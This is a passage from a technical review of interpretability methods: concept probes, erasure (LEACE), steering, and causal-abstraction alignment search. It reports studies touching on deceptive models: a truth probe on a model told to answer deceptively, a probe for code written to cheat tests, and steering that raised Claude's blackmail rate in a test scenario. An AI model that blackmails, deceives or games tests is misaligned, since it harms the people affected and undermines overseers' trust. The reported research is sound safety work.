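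Another problem is that v is a reading direction, but the test needs a writing direction. In the earlier example, the activation is (s + n, n), where s is the concept and n is noise. If the class score is −n, the concept has no effect on it. But least squares gives the direction (1, −1), and moving along it lowers n, so S is positive for every image and the TCAV score is 1. S is zero along the writing direction, (1, 0). Pahde and colleagues confirmed the problem on artificial bird images designed so that the classifier had to use known concepts. Directions from linear classifiers gave noisy sensitivity maps and unreliable TCAV scores, while vectors fitted by predicting the activation from the label located the concepts precisely.

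For language models, Wang and colleagues measure how sensitive the training loss is to everything a probe reads. Let g be the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activation, and let the columns of U be perpendicular unit vectors that span the probe's directions. The share of the gradient that falls in this subspace is

Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²,

summed over many tokens. They compare it with the share expected for a random subspace of the same dimension, then subtract the result for a control task with random labels.

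In Pythia-1B, sensitivity to parts of speech peaked within roughly the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and then declined, although the probe's selectivity stayed high. Sensitivity first peaked before selectivity rose most steeply for 9 of 12 linguistic properties in this model and 11 of 12 in the smaller Pythia-410M. A probe's ability to read a concept can therefore change separately from how much the loss responds to that concept. The model may still use parts of speech after the decline, because sensitivity is a derivative and measures only the effect of tiny changes. A layer that only detects whether a concept is above some threshold has a derivative of zero on either side of that threshold.

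### Erasing a concept

Removal tests make a larger change. In amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, researchers erase a concept from the activations and measure how much worse the model performs. They train a linear probe, scale its weights to a vector w of length 1, and replace each activation with

h − (w · h)w.

To test whether a model uses a property, Elazar and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the property from the model's activations, then removed the direction the probe relied on. They trained a new probe on the result and repeated the process until no probe beat guessing. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. They found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the model's predictions depend on the property.

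Repeated projection can remove too much. With the activation (s + n, n), the first round removes the component along (1, −1) and leaves n + s/2 in both entries. If s is +1 or −1 and n is normal with variance 1, the sign of n + s/2 still matches s 69% of the time. The second round removes the component along (1, 1) and leaves (0, 0). This removes n along with the concept, so any damage to the model's predictions might come from losing n.

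LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, erases a concept in a single step:

h′ = h − M⁻¹PM(h − μ).

Here μ is the average activation and M = Σ^(−1/2) rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P projects onto the directions that correlate with the concept labels after this rescaling, and M⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. (If Σ has no inverse, pseudo-inverses take its place.) For a yes-or-no concept, let δ = μ₊ − μ₋ be the difference of means and w = Σ⁻¹δ the least-squares reading direction. The formula then becomes

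h′ = h − δ [w · (h − μ)] / (w · δ).

LEACE therefore measures the concept along a reading direction and subtracts it along a writing direction. In the example, it turns (s + n, n) into (n, n), which removes only the concept.

The guarantee follows from the averages. If a share p of the examples has the concept, the average of the positive group is μ + (1 − p)δ. The formula subtracts (1 − p)δ from it, which leaves μ, and the average of the negative group also becomes μ. Any linear score now has the same average, m, in both groups. For a convex loss L, such as squared error or the logistic loss, Jensen's inequality gives

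E[L(score, label)] ≥ E[L(m, label)].

The right side is the loss from guessing m every time, so no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess. Among all affine functions with this property, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the activations.

LEACE's guarantee covers convex losses but not accuracy. Suppose an activation equals 1 in 90% of positive examples and −9 in the rest, with the signs reversed for negative examples. The average is zero for both classes, so LEACE changes nothing, yet a cut-off at zero classifies 90% of the examples correctly.

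Non-linear computations can still recover a concept after linear erasure. Suppose an entry of the activation is 0 when the concept is absent and +2 or −2 equally often when it is present. The entry averages zero in both cases, but two ReLU units in the next layer can compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x| and recover the concept perfectly. Attention can also copy the concept back from other tokens, so Belrose and colleagues sometimes apply LEACE at every layer. If behaviour stays the same after an erasure, the model may still use the concept non-linearly.

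A change in behaviour can mislead as well. Suppose an activation is (belly, reeds), with entries of 0 or 1, half the birds have yellow bellies, and reeds appear with 90% of them and with 10% of the others. Equalising the averages for "yellow belly" changes the reeds entry to

reeds − 0.8(belly − 0.5).

A yellow-bellied bird among reeds now has a reeds entry of 0.6 instead of 1, and a white-bellied bird on a lawn has 0.4 instead of 0. For a classifier that uses only the reeds entry, the difference between these birds shrinks from 1 to 0.2, and an observer could wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on belly color.

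### Adding a concept

Steering replaces h with h + αv, where α is the dose. At very small doses, the output changes by about α times the derivative that TCAV uses. Larger doses can push the activation across thresholds, so they can reveal effects that the derivative misses. The dose is easiest to interpret when compared with the normal variation in activations. If activations with and without a concept differ by 2 units along v, a dose of 2 adds about as much of the concept as a real example would, and a dose of 20 adds ten times as much.

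Steering is more convincing if the effect grows with the size of the added vector and reverses when its sign is flipped, while a random vector of the same length has little effect. These checks do not rule out side effects. If v is a difference of means from the photographs with reeds, adding one unit of "yellow belly" also adds 0.8 units of reeds. In a language model, the residual stream carries the added vector to the unembedding, where it directly raises the score of token y by about αu_y · v. Steering could therefore change behaviour by changing which words the model writes, as the outside reviewer suspected when Anthropic removed the direction for "fake".

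Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives preliminary evidence that two directions with the same apparent meaning can have different effects. When a model was asked for the colour of grass in one word, two features that both seemed to represent "green" activated. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and reconstructs what the non-linear MLP blocks add to the residual stream. Inhibiting one feature changed the answer to "Red". Inhibiting the other had no effect, so this test alone would have made it look unused. But when the model was asked for green's hexadecimal colour code, inhibiting that second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

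The similar-looking features differed in which later features they feed into. Claude Opus 4.7 was given ten groups of these features and had to predict which feature in each group would change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw the texts that most activated each feature, and 0.381 when it also saw the connections to later features. The connections help, but intervening on a feature is still necessary to know what it does.

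### Taking a truth probe apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues examined a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer deceptively and had it reply "True" or "False" to factual statements about subjects such as cities and inventors. At layer 20, the probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

A sparse autoencoder rebuilt these activations from 16,384 features, each with a strength fᵢ and a direction dᵢ. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by |w · dᵢ|, their alignment with the probe's direction w. They also ranked them by the average size of the derivative of the model's "True" score minus its "False" score with respect to fᵢ. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Chance would give fewer than one, so the rankings are related, but only weakly.

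They then removed sets of features by subtracting each fᵢdᵢ from the activation and letting the model continue. Removing features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still always answered "True" or "False". On statements not used to choose the features, the gap was smaller. Removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

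A further comparison, averaged over five random seeds, included the probe's whole direction:

| Removed from the activation | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% | – |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
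| 16 features with the largest derivatives | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The probe's direction affects the answers, but choosing features by their alignment with the probe fails to identify the influential ones. Alignment ignores how active a feature is, while the feature's contribution to the probe's score, fᵢ(w · dᵢ), depends on both. The features chosen with activity in mind flipped almost as many answers as the whole direction. The most aligned features were active too, since removing them took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared features.

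Removing the 16 shared features did not make the model more honest. Across 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, which implies that about 74 correct answers became wrong and 16 wrong answers became correct. More answers flipped to "False" partly because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, leaving only 90 "False" answers that could flip. But the rate was also higher, with 12% of "True" answers flipping compared with 4% of "False" ones. The features seem to push the model towards answering "True" rather than track whether a statement is true.

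### What drives a probe and what drives the output

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced the computations that lead to a probe's score. They replaced the MLP blocks of Gemma-2-2B with a cross-layer transcoder and worked backwards from a target to find the features that contributed to it. Such graphs usually explain the score of the next token. Palit and colleagues built a second graph for the score of a concept probe, then removed the features, or nodes, that appeared in only one graph or in both:

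| Concept | Probe score before | After removing probe-only nodes (tokens changed) | After removing output-only nodes (tokens changed) | After removing shared nodes (tokens changed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

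The "tokens changed" figures are the share of prompts for which the most likely next token changed. Removing probe-only nodes weakened the probe's score but never changed the token, except for truthfulness. Removing output-only nodes changed tokens without weakening the probe's score.

Palit and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that knowing and saying use separate circuits, because the way they built the graphs partly guarantees the result. Each graph keeps only the nodes that together account for 80% of the estimated effect on its target. A node missing from the output graph should therefore have little effect on the next token, and the zeros in the table mainly confirm that the estimates are good. The output-only sets were also 1.8 to 4.2 times as large as the probe-only sets, and a new token counts as a change even if it is a synonym. Removing the nodes shared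 by both graphs lowered the truthfulness score more than removing the probe-only nodes did, and changed two thirds of the tokens.

Looking only at the next token is also a narrow test of whether a model uses a concept. In one of Palit and colleagues' examples, a report quotes a toxic message and the model predicts that the platform "removed" it. Recognising the toxicity might affect a later sentence but not that word.

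The graphs do show what a probe responds to. Two features in the first layer accounted for most of the toxicity score, one for insults about people's intelligence and one for expletives and slurs. The probe had learned from pairs of toxic sentences and polite rewrites, which differ in these kinds of words, so its score may reflect offensive vocabulary more than an intent to harm.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

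In April 2026, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported interventions with much larger effects on behaviour. They studied 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, without naming the emotion or using direct synonyms. The emotion's vector is the average activation over its stories minus the average over the stories for other emotions. The researchers also removed the main directions of variation found in neutral dialogues.

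They tested the vectors in a blackmail scenario like the one in the Jacobian-lens experiment. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, and that steering the opposite way reduced it to zero. The Decoder, a trade publication, describes separate interventions on the two vectors. If the 72% came from steering with both at once, the whole increase cannot be attributed to the "desperate" vector alone. The unsteered rate was zero in the Jacobian-lens experiment, and it may have been higher here because this experiment used an early, unreleased version of the model.

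The effect is large and reverses when the sign of the vectors is flipped, which is good evidence that these directions influence the choice to blackmail but weaker evidence that "desperate" is the right name. Barenholtz shows that reading emotions from stories is weak evidence for the name. Averaged static word vectors distinguished 12 emotions in similar stories with AUROCs of 0.84–0.88, and even directions built only from the emotion words reached 0.75–0.80. One of Anthropic's stories for "desperate" describes a jobless man who faces arrest and whose wife has left him. It never uses the word "desperate", but it contains many words that often appear near it. Barenholtz notes that this comparison cannot test the steering results.

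*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises an objection that applies to steering. The man in the story is desperate, but he also has few good options. A difference of means includes both, so the vector might work by making the model treat its own situation as having few good options, without any separate representation of desperation. On this view, steering succeeds when situations and emotions are closely correlated. To distinguish the two accounts, researchers would need cases where the situation occurs without the emotion, such as a character who has no way out but remains calm.

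Goldenberg and Gross, who study human emotion, accept that the vectors affect the output but deny that this makes them functional emotions. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and they see no comparable reorganisation in Claude. Part of their argument is that every pass through the network has the same fixed structure. But attention weights depend on the activations, so a vector could in principle change what the model attends to. Whether emotion vectors do this the way fear does has to be measured. For a concept map, it is enough that the vectors affect the output, since a coordinate can be causally important without being an emotion in the psychological sense.

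It is unclear how far the result extends to other models. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found similar geometry in two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, but they did not steer either model. In both, the main direction of variation among emotion vectors correlated with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The correlation peaked at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, compared with 0.81 in Claude. In Gemma it was strongest in early layers and nearly vanished by the middle layers, so an experimenter who used the same layer as in Claude could miss it.

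Anthropic also tested several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, which normally recognises the blackmail scenario as a test and refuses. Only one feature made the model blackmail when strengthened. That feature's later connections suggested acting on desperation, while those of the other features suggested discussing it.

### Abnormal activations and backup copies

An intervention can produce an activation that no real input would produce. Suppose a later unit responds only when the value along v exceeds 3, and real inputs never take it above 1. Steering by 5 activates the unit and changes the output, but this change doesn't explain anything the model does without steering, when the unit is inactive.

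Checking that the output still makes sense catches only severe damage. Tiwari and colleagues count a response as coherent if it is "True" or "False", but a badly distorted activation could produce either answer. They therefore also measured how far the next-token probabilities moved. Removing the shared features caused an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.11. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of that size still allows a single token's probability to change by up to 0.23. Removing more features did not always have more effect. The share of answers that flipped peaked at 31% with 96 shared features removed and fell to 10% with 126, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. Replacing a coordinate with its value from another real input keeps it within its normal range, but its combination with the rest of the activation may still be unusual.

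Redundancy causes the opposite error. If a later layer computes max(a, b), and a and b both equal 1 when a statement is true, removing either one alone changes nothing. Testing them one at a time would therefore suggest that the model uses neither. LEACE avoids this problem within a layer because it equalises the averages of every entry at once, but copies of the concept at other tokens can survive. Later layers may also compensate. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another often took over part of its effect, which they called the Hydra effect.

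Sometimes an attempt to remove a concept fails because the edit misses the concept. Tiwari and colleagues tested their method on a Qwen3-8B probe that detects code written to cheat visible tests. The sparse autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's margin. Removing the aligned features changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed activations but almost none on the original ones, because most of the signal the probe used was in the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

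## Matching activations to the variables of an algorithm

The tests so far change one concept and check whether the output changes as we would expect from the concept's name. Causal abstraction applies the same idea to a whole computation. A researcher writes down an algorithm that might explain the network, with named variables for the intermediate steps. The network implements the algorithm if every variable has a counterpart in the activations, and changing the counterpart always has the same effect on the output as changing the variable.

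### What counts as implementing an algorithm

The standard test case comes from psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, (a, b) and (c, d), and the answer is true if both pairs match or neither does:

(a = b) = (c = d).

An obvious algorithm computes two variables, "a = b" and "c = d", and then compares them. A network could get the same answers another way, so we can't tell from its accuracy on the task whether it has these variables.

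Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small hand-built network that does have them. In a slightly simplified version, every object is a 0 or a 1, and the first layer has four units:

ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), ReLU(c − d), ReLU(d − c).

The first two units add up to 0 if a = b and to 1 otherwise, and the last two do the same for c and d. Later layers output "true" if the two sums are equal. For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the sums are 0 and 1, so the output is "false". If we replace the values of the first two units with those from a run on (1, 0, 0, 0), where a and b differ, both sums are 1 and the output becomes "true". The algorithm gives the same result when we change "a = b" to false, because "c = d" is also false and the two variables then match.

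This kind of copying is called an interchange intervention. The base is the input whose run we modify, and the source is the input that supplies the copied values.

### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, therefore search for suitable directions. Their method, distributed alignment search, works as follows:

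1. Run the network on the base and the source, and record the activations h_b and h_s at one layer.
2. Multiply both by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates the space without changing lengths or angles.
3. Assign k of the rotated coordinates to a variable, and overwrite their values in the base with those from the source.
4. Rotate back by multiplying by R⁻¹, which for an orthogonal matrix is simply Rᵀ.
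5. Put the result in place of the base's activation and let the rest of the network run.
6. In the algorithm, give the variable the value it has for the source, and compare the two answers.

If D is a diagonal matrix with ones at the k assigned coordinates and zeros elsewhere, steps 2 to 4 amount to

h′ = h_b + RᵀDR(h_s − h_b).

Gradient descent adjusts R, while the network's weights stay fixed, to make the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. Researchers originally chose k by trial and error, but in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues learned it during training too.

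To see why the rotation helps, let p be 0 if a and b match and 1 if they differ, and let q be the same for c and d. Suppose a layer stores them as

h = (0.8p − 0.6q, 0.6p + 0.8q),

and later layers answer "true" if p and q are less than 0.5 apart. The matrix R with rows (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) recovers p and q. Assign the first rotated coordinate to "a = b":

| | Objects | Activation h | After rotation (p, q) | Answer |
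|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A, A, B, C | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | false |
| Source | D, E, F, F | (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0) | false |
| Base after the swap | – | (0.2, 1.4) | (1, 1) | true |

The algorithm also outputs "true", because both of its variables are now false. Copying the first entry of h without rotating would give (0.8, 0.8), which corresponds to p = 1.12 and q = 0.16, and the network would wrongly output "false".

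Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. If matching and differing pairs are equally common and independent, swapping nothing and copying the whole activation from the source both score 50% on this task. Scores near 50% are therefore not evidence that the network matches the algorithm.

The assigned rows of R form a restricted kind of concept map. Because R⁻¹ = Rᵀ, each row must be both the reading direction and the writing direction. These directions differ in the earlier example with h = (s + n, n), where s is the concept and n is noise. No single row can therefore swap s cleanly, although a general invertible matrix could.

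Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested the method on a three-layer network that solved the equality task perfectly. With 16 neurons per layer and eight coordinates per variable, the algorithm with both equalities reached 100% accuracy in the first layer, 57% in the second and 50% in the third. The best match between variables and groups of individual neurons reached only 73%. An algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and does all the comparisons in the last step stayed near 50%. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the swaps used for training.

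Even a perfect match can lead researchers to give a subspace the wrong name. In a second experiment, the language model BERT classified whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A subspace in layer 9 perfectly matched the variable "the first word entails the second". But when Geiger, Wu and colleagues searched within that subspace, they could split it almost perfectly (97–98%) into two parts, one for the identity of each word. BERT had stored both words there, and later layers could compute the relation between them. The "a = b" subspace in the equality network did not split in this way.

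*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) still uses the method, but it can fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the carry digit in four-digit arithmetic. On 64 held-out pairs of problems, swapping the best subspace produced the exact answer predicted by the algorithm in 1.6% of cases for one version of the model and 12.5% for another. Scores were about as low on the pairs used to select the subspace (3.1% and 9.4%), so the search had found little that could generalize to new problems. The model may still use carries in a form or place that the search did not cover.

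### With any invertible map, everything matches

The definition of causal abstraction does not require a rotation. One could replace R with any invertible function φ: apply φ to both activations, swap coordinates, and apply φ⁻¹. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test then excludes nothing. Any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it, provided that five assumptions hold:

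- One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of all texts and all digital images.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, for each possible answer, some activation makes the network give that answer.
- The network is large enough to give each variable its own coordinate, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
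- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption. For two given inputs to produce the same activations, some weight would have to equal one exact number, which has probability zero. There are countably many pairs of inputs, so the probability that at least one pair produces the same activations is also zero. The proof ignores rounding in real computers.

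The φ constructed in the proof works like a lookup table. It gives each input's activation new coordinates, each of which is enough to identify the input. For example, the activation for input 17 might become (17, 17), and the one for input 42, (42, 42). If the first coordinate is assigned to "a = b" and the second is left unassigned, the swap with 17 as the base and 42 as the source replaces only the first coordinate and gives (42, 17).

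No input produces (42, 17), so we can still choose where φ⁻¹ sends it. Suppose the first pair differs in input 42 and the second in input 17. The algorithm then answers "true", so we let φ⁻¹ send (42, 17) to an activation at which the network also answers "true". The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. Since the network is continuous, all activations close enough to this one give the same answer, so there are always unused ones left. Doing this for every combination, layer by layer, gives an accuracy of 100%.

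The map φ carries out the entire algorithm, and the network only has to be able to produce each answer. An unrestricted map can therefore supply a computation that the network never performs, whereas an invertible linear map can mix up the names of concepts.

### Matches with untrained networks

A theorem about lookup tables might have little practical importance if nobody could fit such maps. Sutter and colleagues tried it with reversible neural networks. These split the activation into two halves, x and y, and compute

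x′ = x + F(y), y′ = y + G(x′),

where F and G are ordinary small networks. Subtracting G(x′) and then F(y) undoes the step exactly, and stacking more steps makes the map more flexible.

As in the original study, rotations on the equality task gave much lower accuracy in the third layer than in the first. With a ten-step reversible map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the variables no longer appeared to be in particular layers. The most complex maps also exceeded 80% accuracy on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task.

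Accuracy stayed near 50% for the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, even with reversible maps. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, and the maps fitted more than 99% of swaps when trained on 1,000 examples, but at most 55% when trained on 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues conclude that their maps were too small for the lookup table this algorithm would require.

They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango at a bar, and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has a single variable for the order of the names, which determines whether it answers with the first name or the second. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet reversible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, and less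 accurately to the two small trained models that failed the task.

Rotations did much worse on untrained models. In the 410-million-parameter model, they came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress on the task. At some points their accuracy exceeded the model's, so even a rotation may contribute something that the model has not learned.

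### Which maps to allow

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow any invertible map, even a perfect score is no evidence. The same trade-off caused the dispute over how powerful probes should be, and it remains when researchers use interventions instead. A high score from a rotation is informative only to the extent that researchers have independent reason to expect the network to use linear directions.

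One experiment shows what the restriction can achieve. Consider two algorithms that always give the same answer:

- [(a = b) and (c = d)] or [(c = d) and (e = f)]
- (c = d) and [(a = b) or (e = f)]

Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the first algorithm's intermediate variables in its second layer, and another to store the second algorithm's variables there. In that layer, rotations matched the correct algorithm perfectly in both networks, while the match with the wrong algorithm reached about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. Reversible maps matched both algorithms almost perfectly in both networks. However, the training had placed each variable in designated neurons, so a rotation was almost certain to find them. The experiment shows that linear maps can distinguish algorithms when the encoding is linear, but not how often networks encode variables that way.

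Some networks do not store an algorithm's variables in separate linear subspaces. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, which store each symbol as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude. If the same symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along one line, and no rotation can give them separate coordinates. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model, but this is only weak support for linear maps because most searches in language models have used linear methods.

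### Illusions from linear maps

Restricting the search to rotations doesn't prevent every false match either. In 2024 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that swapping a subspace can change a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, without controlling the intended feature. They called this an interpretability illusion.

An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose the activation at one token is (u, d). The first entry, u, is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but later layers ignore it. The second entry, d, is 0 for every real input, although later layers would respond if it changed. The information the model really uses is a number w at another token, which is also 1 or −1. The model answers "true" if

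w + 2d > 0.

We assign the direction (1, 1)/√2 to the variable "the statement is true". The base is a false statement with activations (−1, 0), and the source is a true one with activations (1, 0). The swap adds (1, 1) to the base, giving (0, 1). Since w is still −1, the sum is −1 + 2 = 1, and the answer changes to "true". Swapping from a false source into a true base works equally well, and swaps between two true or two false statements change nothing. Interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 100%, although u does not affect the model's output and d is not normally used. The swap works because it uses the difference in u between the two statements to change d, which affects the answer.

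Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating the method, and that what counts as an illusion depends on how one defines causality. In the example, the swap does control the answer, which is enough for someone who only wants to control the model. But it is false as an account of how the model answers without intervention, because d is then always 0 and contributes nothing.

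Swapping the two entries separately would reveal the problem, since neither swap changes any answer. One could also check whether the swapped activations resemble real ones, which always have d = 0 in this example. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version of the method that sets aside a subspace, the behavioural null-space, for activity that does not affect behaviour. Here, u belongs in that subspace, but the fitted direction combines it with d.

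### Several explanations for one network

Even without such an illusion, a match may not be unique. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match different subspaces of it. In the terms used for concept recovery, the explanation is not identifiable from interventions alone.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small example in which a circuit for the equality task computes two variables. The first, d₁, is "a = b". The second, d₂, is the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four objects. We can define a new variable e, which is true if d₁ and d₂ have the same value. Since d₂ is true exactly when "a = b" and "c = d" are both true or both false, e always equals "c = d". For example, if the first pair differs and the final answer is "true", e is false,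 and the second pair must differ too.

Anyone who knows d₁ and e can recover d₂, so the relabelling is invertible. Changing e while keeping d₁ fixed flips d₂, and so flips the answer, just as changing "c = d" would in the original algorithm. The circuit therefore matches the algorithm that makes two separate comparisons, although it never computes "c = d" as a separate step.

A rotation could not produce this match, because e is not a weighted sum of d₁ and d₂. But linear maps can still allow more than one match. In BERT, the same subspace matched both the entailment relation and the identities of the two words. The two descriptions are compatible, since the words determine the relation, but they imply different things about what BERT has already computed at that layer.

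Two papers treat this freedom as part of the theory. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the map between a given network and a given algorithm is not unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions does not determine where the network represents each variable. Determining this also requires an alignment that assigns each variable a separate block of the network.

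### Prediction on new inputs

The most common reply to the theorem is that it proves only that a map exists. It does not show that anyone could learn the map from limited data, or that the map would work on inputs it was not built for. Sutter and colleagues themselves describe their construction as an extreme form of overfitting, since it requires complete knowledge of the network and its inputs.

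The near-perfect scores on untrained Pythia models came from test sentences that were new but used the same names as the maps' training data. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, even complex maps no longer matched the untrained model to the algorithm. A useful test set therefore has to differ from the training set in whatever the map could have memorised.

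Concept names need the same kind of test. If yellow bellies and reeds always appear together in the photographs, every swap changes both, so an algorithm with the variable "yellow belly" will perfectly match a classifier that relies on reeds.

In response to Sutter and colleagues, Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that on a loose enough definition of implementation, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to accept that a network implements every algorithm that some invertible map matches to it, because the map would in principle let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation, because people usually want to know what a system will do with inputs they haven't tried, or after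 further training.

Their example is a child who can solve the equality task with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, they should also be able to solve it with arrows pointing up or down. If they can't, their variable was at best "same shape or expression" rather than "same". They also cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would answer correctly on unfamiliar versions of a task. For example, a question about whether a price lies within a range might use a different currency.

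In part of this reply, Geiger, Harding and Icard understate the problem. They write that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required maps even with multi-layered reversible networks. That is true for the algorithm that stores the first object, but Sutter and colleagues did learn reversible maps that gave near-perfect matches for the other equality algorithms and for the task with names.

Another suggestion is to report how complex a map has to be to reach a given accuracy. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer reversible map matched the algorithm almost perfectly both before training and throughout it. Maps with one or two layers did so only later in training. The simplest map that works therefore changes as the model learns, even though the best achievable score does not. But nobody has a principled rule for how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex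 map, and researchers never settled the equivalent question for probes.

Testing on new names ruled out the match with the untrained model, but it does not explain the reversible map's advantage over the rotation in the fully trained model. There, the reversible map still matched the algorithm perfectly on new names, while the rotation was reasonably accurate but not perfect. The map's advantage could come from a variable that the model encodes non-linearly or from computation that the map itself adds.

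## Human concepts and the network's own units

A list of named concepts and an algorithm written down in advance both reflect how people divide up a task, and a network may divide it differently. It might rely on something people have no word for, or spread one human concept over dozens of units. Researchers disagree about where to look for the network's own units. Some start from labelled concepts and extend the list, while others use a sparse autoencoder to find candidate directions or return to studying single neurons. Some variables also seem to be represented along a curve instead of a direction.

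### Concepts missing from the list

The best argument for starting with human concepts is that people usually already have a question. A doctor who wants to know whether a model encodes a tumour's stage needs a coordinate for stage, whatever units the model computes with, and can use labelled cases to check whether that coordinate is accurate. The main risk is that the list of concepts leaves out something the model relies on.

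Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for missing concepts through their effect on the listed ones. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. Getting closer to one pole normally means getting further from the other. But diving into the ocean brings the traveller closer to both, which someone without a concept of depth can't explain.

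All three pairs of concepts are negatively correlated here. Greater depth goes with a shorter northern distance, and a shorter northern distance goes with a longer southern one, so the traveller expects greater depth to go with a longer southern distance, but it goes with a shorter one. Parisini and colleagues call three concepts frustrated when the product of their three pairwise signs is negative, a term they take from the physics of magnets. They describe this as a contradiction, which is too strong, because three quantities can easily be correlated in this way, and the pattern is surprising only to someone who infers the third correlation from the other two.

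A missing concept has no labels, so the candidates come from a sparse autoencoder. The method trains it on a set of activations, along with a bottleneck model for the listed concepts and an ordinary classifier with one hidden layer. It then compares any two directions u and v by

uᵀFv / √(uᵀFu × vᵀFv), where F = average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ.

Here p is the classifier's probability for the class, g is the gradient of its score, and the average covers activations near the decision boundary. The resulting cosine counts only the directions to which the classification is sensitive. An autoencoder direction frustrates two listed concepts if their similarity to each other has the opposite sign to the product of their similarities to that direction. The size of the largest such product, between 0 and 1, measures how frustrated the pair is.

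Parisini and colleagues also derive how much a missing concept costs. In a model where all concepts are normally distributed and the class depends on whether a weighted sum of them is positive, the best accuracy from the listed concepts alone is

1/2 + (1/π) arctan √(S/N),

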